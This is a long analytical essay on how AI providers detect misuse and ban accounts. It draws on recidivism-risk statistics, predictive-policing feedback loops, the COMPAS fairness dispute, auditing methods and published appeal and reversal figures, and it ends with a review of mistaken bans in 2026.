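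They calculated the margin for one person by taking a standard formula, Wilson's interval, and changing the number of people from 116 to one. The formula gives a wider margin for a smaller sample because a small sample provides less information about the group it came from. Imrey and Dawid objected that this change does not turn a statement about a group into a statement about a person. It only describes an imaginary sample, since a real sample of one person cannot have a reoffending rate of 35 per cent. They added that the formula is inaccurate for very small samples. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true risk 95 per cent of the time, but if the true risk is 20 per cent, an interval from a real sample of one contains it only 80 per cent of the time.

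Hanson and Howard, whose earlier reply Imrey and Dawid cite, pointed out that a person either reoffends or does not, so the outcome is 1 or 0. Any range that covers 95 per cent of the possible outcomes must therefore run from 0 to 1 whenever the probability of reoffending is between 5 and 95 per cent. This is true of good and poor instruments alike, so a wide range for an individual does not indicate the instrument's quality.

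Imrey and Dawid also asked what "individual risk" could mean. In one hypothetical large group, everyone has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending. In another, 60 per cent are certain to reoffend and 40 per cent never will. If two people are picked at random from either group, the chance that both reoffend is 36 per cent, that exactly one does is 48 per cent, and that neither does is 16 per cent. Because these chances are the same for both groups, no amount of data with one outcome per person can show which group is which. The VRAG data have one outcome per person, so no formula could extract an individual margin from them.

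Imrey and Dawid distinguish between individual and individualised risk. An instrument provides an individualised risk, which is the rate among people who share a person's recorded characteristics. This rate may still be a sensible basis for action. They point out that the authorities would at least consider stepping in if someone had a 50 per cent chance of attempting murder next week, though nobody could say whether the attempt would happen. A court that uses a good instrument can reduce violence overall without knowing which of the people it detained would have been violent.

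Imrey and Dawid are clearly right about the statistics, and the margins of 3 to 91 per cent should not count against any risk score. But part of the critics' worry remains valid. An instrument may leave out relevant features of a person, and Imrey and Dawid accept that few people would want a court to ignore an obvious one, such as a physical disability that rules out violence. They also accept that two instruments can place the same person in different categories, sometimes with no objective reason to prefer either. Likewise, 31 per cent is only one of several defensible figures for an account. If the provider compared the account with those of other novelists instead of all flagged users, the figure might be 2 per cent.

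AI providers do have an advantage that criminologists lack. Imrey and Dawid explain that researchers can estimate a truly individual risk for events that happen repeatedly to the same person, such as migraines or epileptic seizures. Breaking an AI company's rules is that kind of event, as long as the account stays open. Suppose ten of 100 warned users break a rule in the first week. Perhaps all 100 have a 10 per cent chance each week, or perhaps the same ten break the rules every week and the others never do. After ten weeks the provider can tell which is true, because about 65 users will have broken a rule at least once in the first case and only ten in the second.

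A provider could use such records to separate occasional offenders from habitual ones with the same initial score. Violations close together in time are often related, for instance because they belong to one project, and the provider would have to account for this. The method does not help with offline violence, which the provider does not observe.

### Predicting flags instead of misuse

All of this depends on the provider knowing who misused the service. In practice it knows only whom it flagged and which of those its reviewers confirmed, so a score trained on past flags predicts future flags, not necessarily future misuse.

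A calibration check that uses the same flags will not reveal the problem. Suppose a provider gives 1,000 accounts an 80 per cent chance of another flag, and 800 of them get one. The score looks perfectly calibrated. But if careful reviewers find real misuse in only 240 of the 1,000 accounts, and only false flags in the rest, then the score was more than three times the actual rate of misuse.

Police records have the same defect. Lum and Isaac write that software used to predict crime from them is "predicting future policing, not future crime". They compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, in 2010 with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two mainly poor, non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them, although the estimates suggested that drug use was fairly similar across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran the police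 records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software predicts for police departments where crime will happen. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

They then simulated what happens when extra patrols find extra crime. They added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded in each area the algorithm sent police to, and fed the result into the next day's forecast. The forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the areas the algorithm had already picked.

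The Oakland study did not use predictions that any police force had acted on, as The Markup (2021) notes. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's own summary for HRDAG, makes clear that the comparison also assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. Street dealing may well be more concentrated than drug use. PredPol's founders found in their own Los Angeles research that the overall rate of arrests of people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have relied on the same records.

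Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why the loop occurs. In their model, one officer covers two areas. Each day the officer decides where to go by drawing a ball from an urn, which holds balls of a different colour for each area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely. The officer can find crime only in the area visited, so only that area can gain a ball that day.

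If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to each settles at a random level that depends on the balls the urn started with, so the model never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually goes only to the second area. Ensign and colleagues tried the model on two Oakland neighbourhoods where the true rates would justify sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to one of them, but the model eventually sent all patrols there.

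The model exaggerates the problem for an AI provider, whose software can scan every account, but the provider still rations more expensive checks such as human review. Suppose it divides its reviewers' time between two groups of users in proportion to the violations they confirmed in each group the month before. Reviewers find violations in 10 per cent of the accounts they open in one group and 11 per cent in the other. If the groups start with equal time, the second gets 52 per cent in the next month and about 91 per cent after two years. Reviewers would then confirm about eleven times as many violations that month in the second group, although its violation rate is only slightly higher.

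Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents discovered in heavily patrolled areas. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one area, the police ignore nine in ten of the incidents they discover there and one in ten of those they discover in the other area. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they do not depend on where officers go, but they did not remove it in the model. An AI provider gets few such reports.

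The remedy assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise. An AI provider breaks that assumption by sending reviewers the most suspicious accounts. Counting violations per review instead of in total would remove the effect of unequal attention, but the provider would still know nothing about the accounts nobody reviewed.

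To learn about the misusers its detector misses, the provider has to review some accounts at random, and the reviewers must not know the scores. This takes many reviews when misuse is rare. In the example with a million accounts, the detector leaves 985,550 accounts unflagged, and 500 of them belong to misusers. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would contain about five misusers, but by chance it could easily contain as few as one or as many as nine. The provider's estimate of the share of misusers its detector catches could therefore fall anywhere from about 84 to 98 per cent. Even that rough estimate would require searching the private conversations of almost 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

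## Can one score be fair to every group of users?

Even if a provider knows how many mistakes its detector makes, it still needs to know which users they affect. American courts faced this problem first, in a dispute over the COMPAS risk score. Researchers who studied the dispute proved that a score usually cannot meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them police arrested again within two years. It treated a score of 5 or more out of 10, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

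| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants arrested again | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| Share of those not arrested again who had a medium or high score | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Share of those arrested again who had a low score | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who were arrested again | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

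ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that these error rates were the wrong test. It argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everybody. The last row of the table shows that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found the same for individual scores. For example, 61 per cent of black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants who scored seven reoffended.

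*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the mistake lowers the precision of the scores but hardly changes the error rates that ProPublica complained about, so it does not settle the argument.

### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation connects the figures on both sides. Take a group of N users with a base rate of b. The detector flags sensitivity × b × N misusers. If its precision is 60 per cent, 40 of every 100 flags are wrong, so it makes 40 false flags for every 60 true ones. For any precision, the ratio of false flags to true flags is (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Multiplying the number of true flags by this ratio gives the number of innocent users flagged. Dividing that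 by the (1 − b) × N innocent users in the group gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

false positive rate = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × sensitivity

If precision and sensitivity are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ. Suppose precision and sensitivity are 60 per cent. In a group of 1,000 users with a base rate of 20 per cent, the detector flags 120 of the 200 misusers and 80 of the 800 innocent users, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 10 per cent, it flags 60 of the 100 misusers and 40 of the 900 innocent users, a false positive rate of 4.4 per cent. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent user in the group with more misusers is over twice as likely to be flagged.

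In Broward County, the odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. If COMPAS had had equal precision and sensitivity for both groups, its false positive rate would therefore also have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also caught a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Chouldechova calculated that, to give black defendants the same false positive rate and precision as white defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent.

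Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group, and the average score to be equal across the two groups, both for innocent people and for offenders.

A small example shows why these conditions conflict. Suppose that misusers have an average score of 60 per cent and innocent users 10 per cent. In a group where one user in five is a misuser, the average score is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent, which equals the base rate, as calibration requires. In a group where one user in ten is a misuser, the average is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the group are misusers. The provider can lower the scores in that group to calibrate them, but then misusers or innocent users will no longer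 have the same average score in both groups.

The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or if the score predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Their proof covers any method of assigning scores, so replacing a provider's software with human reviewers would not remove the conflict.

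In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the conflict matters less in practice because few people need exact equality. They found many models with only small gaps between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision, even when base rates differed moderately. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the purpose.

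That tolerance is too loose for an AI provider, because misuse is so rare that almost any gap in false positive rates is small in percentage points. Suppose the base rates in two groups are 0.5 and 0.25 per cent, and precision and sensitivity are again 60 per cent. The false positive rates are then about 0.2 and 0.1 per cent. The gap is only a tenth of a percentage point, but with a million innocent users in each group, the detector wrongly flags about 2,000 people in one and 1,000 in the other.

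A provider should therefore compare groups by ratio as well as by difference. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a rule of this kind in American employment law. If an employer selects members of a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most favoured group, that counts as evidence of adverse impact. A provider would have to apply such a rule to wrongful flags, because almost any detector would pass if the provider compared the shares of innocent users who escape a flag, 99.8 and 99.9 per cent.

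### What should be equal?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that a court should use a single threshold, detaining anyone whose estimated chance of committing a violent crime exceeds it, whatever their race. The threshold would depend on how the harm of detaining someone compares with the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the court should detain people with at least a 50 per cent chance of committing one.

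The researchers tested this on the Broward data with their own risk model, using a threshold that would detain 30 per cent of defendants. It detained 40 per cent of black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32 per cent of black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants. Equalising the last two figures would require a higher threshold for black defendants than for white ones. The researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would then rise by 7 per cent. About 14 per cent of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released.

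Error rates can differ between groups even when a rule treats similar people identically. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) describes an example by Grant in which professional thieves have a 90 per cent chance of reoffending and amateurs 10 per cent. A rule that flags every professional and no amateur seems reasonable. If one group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and another has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs, the rule wrongly flags 53 per cent of those who do not reoffend in the first group and 1 per cent in the second, even though no thief's result depends on which group they belong to.

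Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A bank could judge loan applicants only by the average default rate in their neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. Its scores might be perfectly calibrated for both black and white applicants, but it would refuse creditworthy black applicants who lived in areas with many defaults. The argument for a single threshold therefore depends on the score using all the relevant information.

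Sometimes group membership is itself relevant to predicting risk. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent for men with the same score. A court that applied one threshold to these scores would hold women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk tools for men and women.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose equalising error rates across groups. Under their strictest standard, innocent people have the same chance of being wrongly flagged in every group, and offenders have the same chance of being detected. They argue that this shifts the burden of poor prediction from the people whose behaviour a model predicts badly to the institution that uses the model, which can collect better data.

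Chouldechova showed that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, people who would not reoffend will receive harsher penalties on average in the group with the higher false positive rate. Differences in criminal records did not fully explain the gap in Broward County. After she adjusted for age, sex, past offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a medium or high score were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants who did not reoffend as for similar white defendants.

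Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false positive rate for a group does not mean that a model predicts badly for that group. Their model for violent crime ranked black defendants slightly better than white defendants, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, although its false positive rate for black defendants was much higher. They could equalise the false positive rates by throwing away information about black defendants, but this lowered the AUC for that group to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A court using those scores would choose which black defendants to detain almost at random, instead of detaining those most likely to be violent.

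This is a good argument against forcing error rates to be equal. But a large gap between groups is still a reason to check whether the model lacks information about one of them or learned from biased records.

### When the base rates themselves are wrong

Both positions assume that the measured base rates are accurate. The Oakland drug arrests suggested how policing can distort them, and Chouldechova warns that recidivism data may have the same flaw. In the FBI figures she cites, American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, and they may catch offenders in one group more often than in another.

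Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of error perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but they think it affects some crimes more than others. The racial mix of people arrested for violence matches what victims report, according to research they cite by Skeem and Lowenkamp, while police are more likely to arrest black and Hispanic drug offenders than white ones. The objection is therefore much stronger against a score that predicts any arrest than against one that predicts arrests for violence.

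An AI provider's own reviewers can create the same problem. Suppose two language groups each have 1,000 users, of whom 100 are misusers, and the detector flags 60 misusers and 40 innocent users in each. The reviewers judge the English accounts correctly. In the other language, they rely on poor translations and recognise only half of the misusers, whether flagged or not. The provider's records will then show 70 wrongful flags among 950 apparently innocent users in that group. That is a false positive rate of 7.4 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent in English. The provider may raise the threshold to correct this difference, even though the detector performs equally well in both groups.

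The opposite mistake is worse for users. If reviewers misread slang as threats and confirm all 100 flags in the other language, the records will show 100 per cent precision and no wrongful flags, so the group with the most wrongful sanctions will appear to be the best treated.

One way to test for such errors is to get judgments from people outside the enforcement team. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) took this approach to a dispute about political bias on the social network X, using notes that X's users add to misleading posts. These notes count only if a diverse set of users agrees. Posts by Republicans received such notes 2.3 times as often as posts by Democrats, so biased professional fact-checkers cannot explain the difference. AI conversations are private, so a provider could not ask the public to judge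 them, but it could have fluent speakers review a sample in each language without knowing which accounts the software had flagged.

### Which groups matter on an AI service?

Language is the easiest case, because a provider can see which language a person writes in. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) explains that if a score is miscalibrated between groups, one threshold works like a different threshold for each group. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) reports that Meta normally hides a post if its systems are 80 per cent certain that it is hostile speech. This threshold sets the same standard for Arabic and English only if posts with that rating are hostile equally often in both languages. A provider that corrected its scores separately for each language would still be following the argument for a single threshold, even though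 the raw scores that triggered a sanction would differ.

A score may also be less accurate for people from some cultures, because its risk factors may not be culturally neutral. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) raises this concern after testing the COMPAS recidivism score on Hispanic defendants in Broward County.

Country is harder because misuse may really be more common in some places. If fraud gangs concentrate in one country, a score that uses country will predict fraud better, but it will also raise the score of every honest user there, much like the bank's neighbourhood rule. The provider can reduce the problem by using evidence about each account, such as stolen payment cards or what the user asks for. If country still improves the predictions a lot, statistics cannot settle how much accuracy to give up to avoid judging people by their neighbours, so the provider has to decide.

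Hardt and colleagues' argument is strongest for occupations such as security research, where harmless questions look like an attacker's. Researchers cannot improve the classifier themselves, but the provider can pay to verify who its professional users are.

Disabled users may be too few for a score's errors about them to show up in any average. For example, someone who repeats a request many times because of a memory problem might look like an automated account. A ban could also do more harm to some disabled users, such as a blind person who relies on a model to describe images. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harms can justify unequal thresholds, and mention that a policymaker might set a higher bar for detaining single parents.

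Equalising error rates across all these groups would be difficult, and someone would have to choose which groups to include. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical case against equal false positive rates, notes that base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups. Anyone who wants equal false positive rates by race therefore has to say whether courts should also set a higher threshold for men.

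### Audits without group data

A provider cannot measure a disparity between groups if it does not know who belongs to each one. It can observe a user's language and usually their country, but it rarely knows their race, disability or occupation. Leaving these facts out of the score does not prevent unequal treatment, because other data can reveal them indirectly, as Hardt and colleagues note. For instance, a model might learn to treat a dialect as a warning sign. But collecting the facts would create a sensitive record that links people's race or health to their private conversations.

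Facebook said it did not collect users' race and instead used a proxy called "multicultural affinity", which it inferred from the content people interacted with, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, citing The Wall Street Journal. In 2019, its researchers studied proposed rules for automatically disabling accounts on Instagram, which Facebook owns. Under those rules, users whose activity suggested they were black were about 50 per cent more likely to lose their accounts than users whose activity suggested they were white.

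Employees quoted in The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* said managers told the researchers to stop the work and not to share it with colleagues. Alex Schultz, a Facebook vice-president, denied that the company had ignored research. Instagram reportedly later used a slightly different version of the system, according to Business Insider's *Black Instagram users were 50% more likely than white users* (2020). By November 2021 the parent company, by then renamed Meta, was examining whether its platforms treated users differently by race, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021).

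The Instagram figure shows that sanctions were unequal across groups, but it doesn't show whether mistakes were too. To find that out, the researchers would also have needed to know which of the disabled accounts had broken the rules.

Guessing which group users belong to also distorts the measured gap between groups' wrongful ban rates. Suppose a minority makes up 10 per cent of innocent users, and the provider wrongly bans 3 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everybody else. If its proxy for group membership correctly identifies 70 per cent of the minority and wrongly includes 5 per cent of the others, the wrongful ban rate will appear to be 2.2 per cent in the minority and 1.1 per cent elsewhere, so a threefold gap will look twofold. A proxy can also exaggerate a gap. If people who often discuss racism are more likely to be classed as black, and the same discussions set off a hate speech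 filter, the users it wrongly flags will be more likely to be classed as black, which can make the gap look larger than it is.

Outsiders have even less evidence for judging fairness. *Analyzing COVID-19 disinformation on Twitter using the hashtags #scamdemic and #plandemic* compared suspended and non-suspended Twitter users who had used those two hashtags in 2020. Twitter suspended 21.6 per cent of these users that year, and disproportionately suspended men and non-Hispanic black users. The comparison does not show whether those two groups broke more rules, and outsiders could not repeat it on an AI service because they cannot see the conversations or the bans.

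Experiments avoid some of these problems because the tester knows what each account did. *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (The Markup, 2024) combined Instagram's data on dozens of accounts and users' reports with experiments on the service. Someone testing an AI provider could open matching accounts and send the same harmless requests from each, changing only the language, the dialect or a stated disability. A difference in flags or refusals would be good evidence of unequal treatment.

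Such tests can find bias that doesn't show up in ordinary records. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues of hiring data resampled to give groups equal base rates. The usual measures suggested parity between the groups, but data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications, still showed a gap of about 10 percentage points. However, testers may not write requests the way real users do. A few dozen test accounts are also too few to detect rare wrongful bans, and the provider may close them for breaking its rules on fake accounts.

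The provider can test more precisely for groups it can identify, such as speakers of different languages, by reviewing accounts that score exactly at its threshold. If reviewers find misuse in 60 per cent of the English accounts at the threshold but only 30 per cent of the Arabic ones, Arabic speakers face a stricter standard. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* cites Ayres's warning that comparing all the flagged accounts instead can mislead. One group may have more accounts far above the threshold, which raises the share of its flagged accounts that are misused even if the standard is the same. The test still depends on reviewers judging both languages equally well.

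A provider could ask a random sample of users to volunteer their race, occupation and any disability. An independent body could hold the answers, match them to the provider's flags and release only totals. The survey would have to take place before the provider sanctioned anyone, since banned users have little reason to reply. Even then, people who distrust the company might refuse.

The sample would also have to be large. If the true false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, a survey with 10,000 innocent users in each group will find about 20 wrongful flags in one and 10 in the other. Even if the two rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. For a small group, such as users with a rare disability, a provider might never find enough volunteers. It would learn more from interviewing the people who appeal.

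## Who is banned by mistake?

Appeals are the main public evidence of mistaken bans at an AI company. Twice a year, Anthropic updates a web page, the Transparency Hub, with the number of accounts it has banned, appeals received and bans reversed. The figures for the second half of 2024 are from Anthropic (2025), and the latest are from Anthropic (2026). The last three columns of the table are ratios of these totals.

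| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

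Between the last two half-years, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded at the earlier rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. The company does not explain the change on the page. Its bans may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or it may have restored a large batch of accounts at once.

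The kinds of bans counted may also have changed. Anthropic's August 2025 update mentioned only violations of its usage policy, which covers harmful use. The January 2026 update added violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. More bans therefore do not necessarily mean more dangerous users, since the count may now include people who signed up from countries Anthropic does not serve.

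### Why none of these rates is the error rate

The 0.37 per cent of bans that Anthropic reversed is not the share that were mistaken, because a mistaken ban leads to a reversal only if the user appeals and the reviewer notices the mistake:

reversals = wrongful bans × share of wronged users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers recognised the mistake in half of those cases, Anthropic's 42,000 reversals would imply 168,000 wrongful bans, or 1.5 per cent of the total.

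Even that figure could greatly understate the risk to an ordinary user. A fraudster who registers thousands of accounts with software has little reason to appeal when a provider closes them. If 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts were bulk fakes, and all the wrongful bans fell on the other 1.4 million, then 12 per cent of the bans on real individuals would be wrong, or 3 per cent if every wronged user had appealed and won. Anthropic's totals are compatible with both rates and with many others.

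The 10.6 per cent success rate describes only people who appealed. Wronged users probably appeal more often than guilty ones, which would make the rate higher than the error rate among all bans. But appealing takes little effort, so guilty users appeal too, and reviewers may reject good appeals. For example, a second reviewer may find a crime novelist's messages as alarming as the first did, particularly if both reviewers are software.

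Providers sometimes reverse bans by mistake. In the stalking case, Bloomberg Government reports that the plaintiff alleges OpenAI's software deactivated the man's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to the complaint, a safety team member reviewed the account the next day and judged the suspension an error, although the chat logs named people he was targeting. Police arrested him the following January. If the allegation is right, OpenAI's records would list a correct ban as a wrongful one.

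### How a provider could measure its mistakes

A provider could estimate how often it bans users by mistake by re-reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. Reviewers who took no part in the original decisions would read each account's conversations without seeing the reason for the ban. The provider would mix in some accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that reviewers could not assume every user had broken the rules.

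Providers need to check a separate, large sample of suspected bulk fakes. Suppose the split is the same invented one, with 1.4 million individual accounts and 10 million apparent fakes. If reviewers check 5,000 of the individual accounts and find 150 wrongful bans, the error rate is about 3 per cent, give or take half a point, which means between 35,000 and 49,000 people. If they check 500 of the apparent fakes and find no mistakes, the true error rate there could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 60,000 people, which is more than in the other group. These might be, for example, students who signed up on the same university network in the same week. The provider would have to check about 3,000 apparent fakes and find no mistakes to be fairly sure that it had wrongly banned fewer than 10,000 people in this group.

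The two samples total 8,000 accounts, which would take about 1,300 hours of work at ten minutes each. Anthropic received almost fifty times as many appeals in the first half of 2026.

Re-review will miss any mistake that all the reviewers make. To look for such mistakes, the provider could include accounts whose owners it has already vetted, such as security testers working under contract, and count how many the reviewers would ban.

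### What OpenAI and outside reviewers disclose

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for data and 126,597 reports to the American child-protection body NCMEC in the first half of 2026, but gives no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI does report moderation figures for the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires online services to publish them.

The EU figures are a poor guide to bans. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company records warnings under the heading for suspensions, so some of the "suspended" users may never have lost access. It also counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content.

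In its report for 2024, OpenAI had to describe how accurate its automated moderation was and how often it might be wrong, but it gave no error rate for bans. It wrote that trained staff usually identify the violations behind an account termination through manual review, that internal experts check their work, and that a human reviews each appeal. The same report describes software that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings automatically, so a person may judge the violations while software counts them.

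Comparing appeal results across companies does not help much either. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post based on the EU reports, Maynard calculates that the largest platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6 per cent for YouTube and 93.5 per cent for the online shop SHEIN. Anthropic's 10.6 per cent is close to YouTube's, but most of the complaints to these platforms are not about closed accounts, and a shop can probably recognise a wrongly removed product listing more easily than a company can recognise that it misjudged a private conversation.

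Outside reviewers would be a better check, if companies gave them the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and six social media services, though not AI companies. By March 2026, users had sent it more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which over 5,000 were within its remit, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The platforms supplied the relevant content so rarely that it could properly judge fewer than 150 of those 5,000 cases. It overturned the suspension in 35 per cent of the cases it could judge. That share doesn't measure the platforms' overall error rate, because the users chose to complain and the platforms largely determined which cases the reviewers could examine.

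When a platform sends nothing, the centre decides in the user's favour by default. These default decisions made up 72 per cent of its decisions across all kinds of dispute. Maynard reports that out-of-court bodies decided 85.5 per cent of cases against the platforms, but much of that figure probably reflects missing evidence rather than bad moderation.

### Mistaken and disputed bans in 2026

OpenAI wrote on its status page that an issue "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended" and that it had restored access. It did not give the cause or the number of accounts affected. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of the notice, dates the incident to 5 June and gives its length as 2 hours and 42 minutes.

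Some users say the repair did not restore their accounts. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) claimed that people who waited got their accounts back, while those who appealed at once received a rejection that support staff could not reopen. OpenAI's staff replied that Madbaron had lost the account a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand. In *Account Deactivated*, another user, rvarella, reported receiving the ban email on 5 June, the day of the mass suspension. Staff acknowledged the fault but upheld the ban without giving a reason.

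Outsiders cannot tell whether either user broke the rules, but OpenAI's staff confirmed that they cannot start a second review after a final decision. If a fault causes a wrong decision on the first appeal, that rule makes the mistake permanent. A provider that discovers a fault should therefore reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault lasted.

The only evidence for a second wave, on 25 June, comes from users. *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* (Haruhi968, 2026) describes a rejected appeal, a support case that software closed as a duplicate, and a second appeal that failed within seconds. The post quotes an admission by OpenAI, but the wording matches the notice about the earlier fault. *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, by another subscriber, describes a similar experience. If the second appeal did fail that quickly, OpenAI no longer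 gives every appeal the human review it described in 2024, because no person could read a long account history in a few seconds.

Google reversed a wave of bans without conceding that they were wrong. In February it restricted paying customers who had connected its Gemini models to OpenClaw, an outside tool for running AI agents. Google cited "malicious usage" that slowed the service for others, according to OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users*, an AI-generated summary of news reports. In *Urgent*, a discussion on Google's forum, a reply to a customer named Shen later announced a "system-wide automated unban" for everyone affected. Shen had admitted that he might have used such tools. On 3 March a user in the same discussion reported being banned again and denied using any outside tools. An automatic unban restores people who broke the rule along with people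 who did not, so counting every reversal would overstate Google's mistakes.

The best-documented mistaken ban of the autumn involved security work. On 23 October, OpenAI banned a researcher who posts as @log4j for "Cyber Abuse", two days after he published his analysis of his own Samsung television's software. He also lost about $500 in credit, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's article *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). On 3 November he posted an email in which OpenAI apologised, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored it. Meanwhile, an OpenAI researcher known as roon had written that the blocks were mostly accidental, because the boundary is hard to draw, and that the company had never forbidden reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works).

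Other users have reported such bans from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, since 12 October, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, which summarises Koebler's (2026) reporting in *Reverse Engineer Anything*. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) also reports that OpenAI called the blocks accidental. Such a successful appeal is evidence about every other ban the same classifier caused, and a provider could re-review them all without waiting for more appeals.

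Anthropic's users complained of refusals instead of bans. Cornelißen (2026) explains in the German article *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that when a classifier flags a request to one of Anthropic's newest models as a cybersecurity matter, an older model answers it and handles the session until the user switches back. A mistaken flag harms the user much less than a mistaken ban, since the user keeps the account, the conversations and most of the help.

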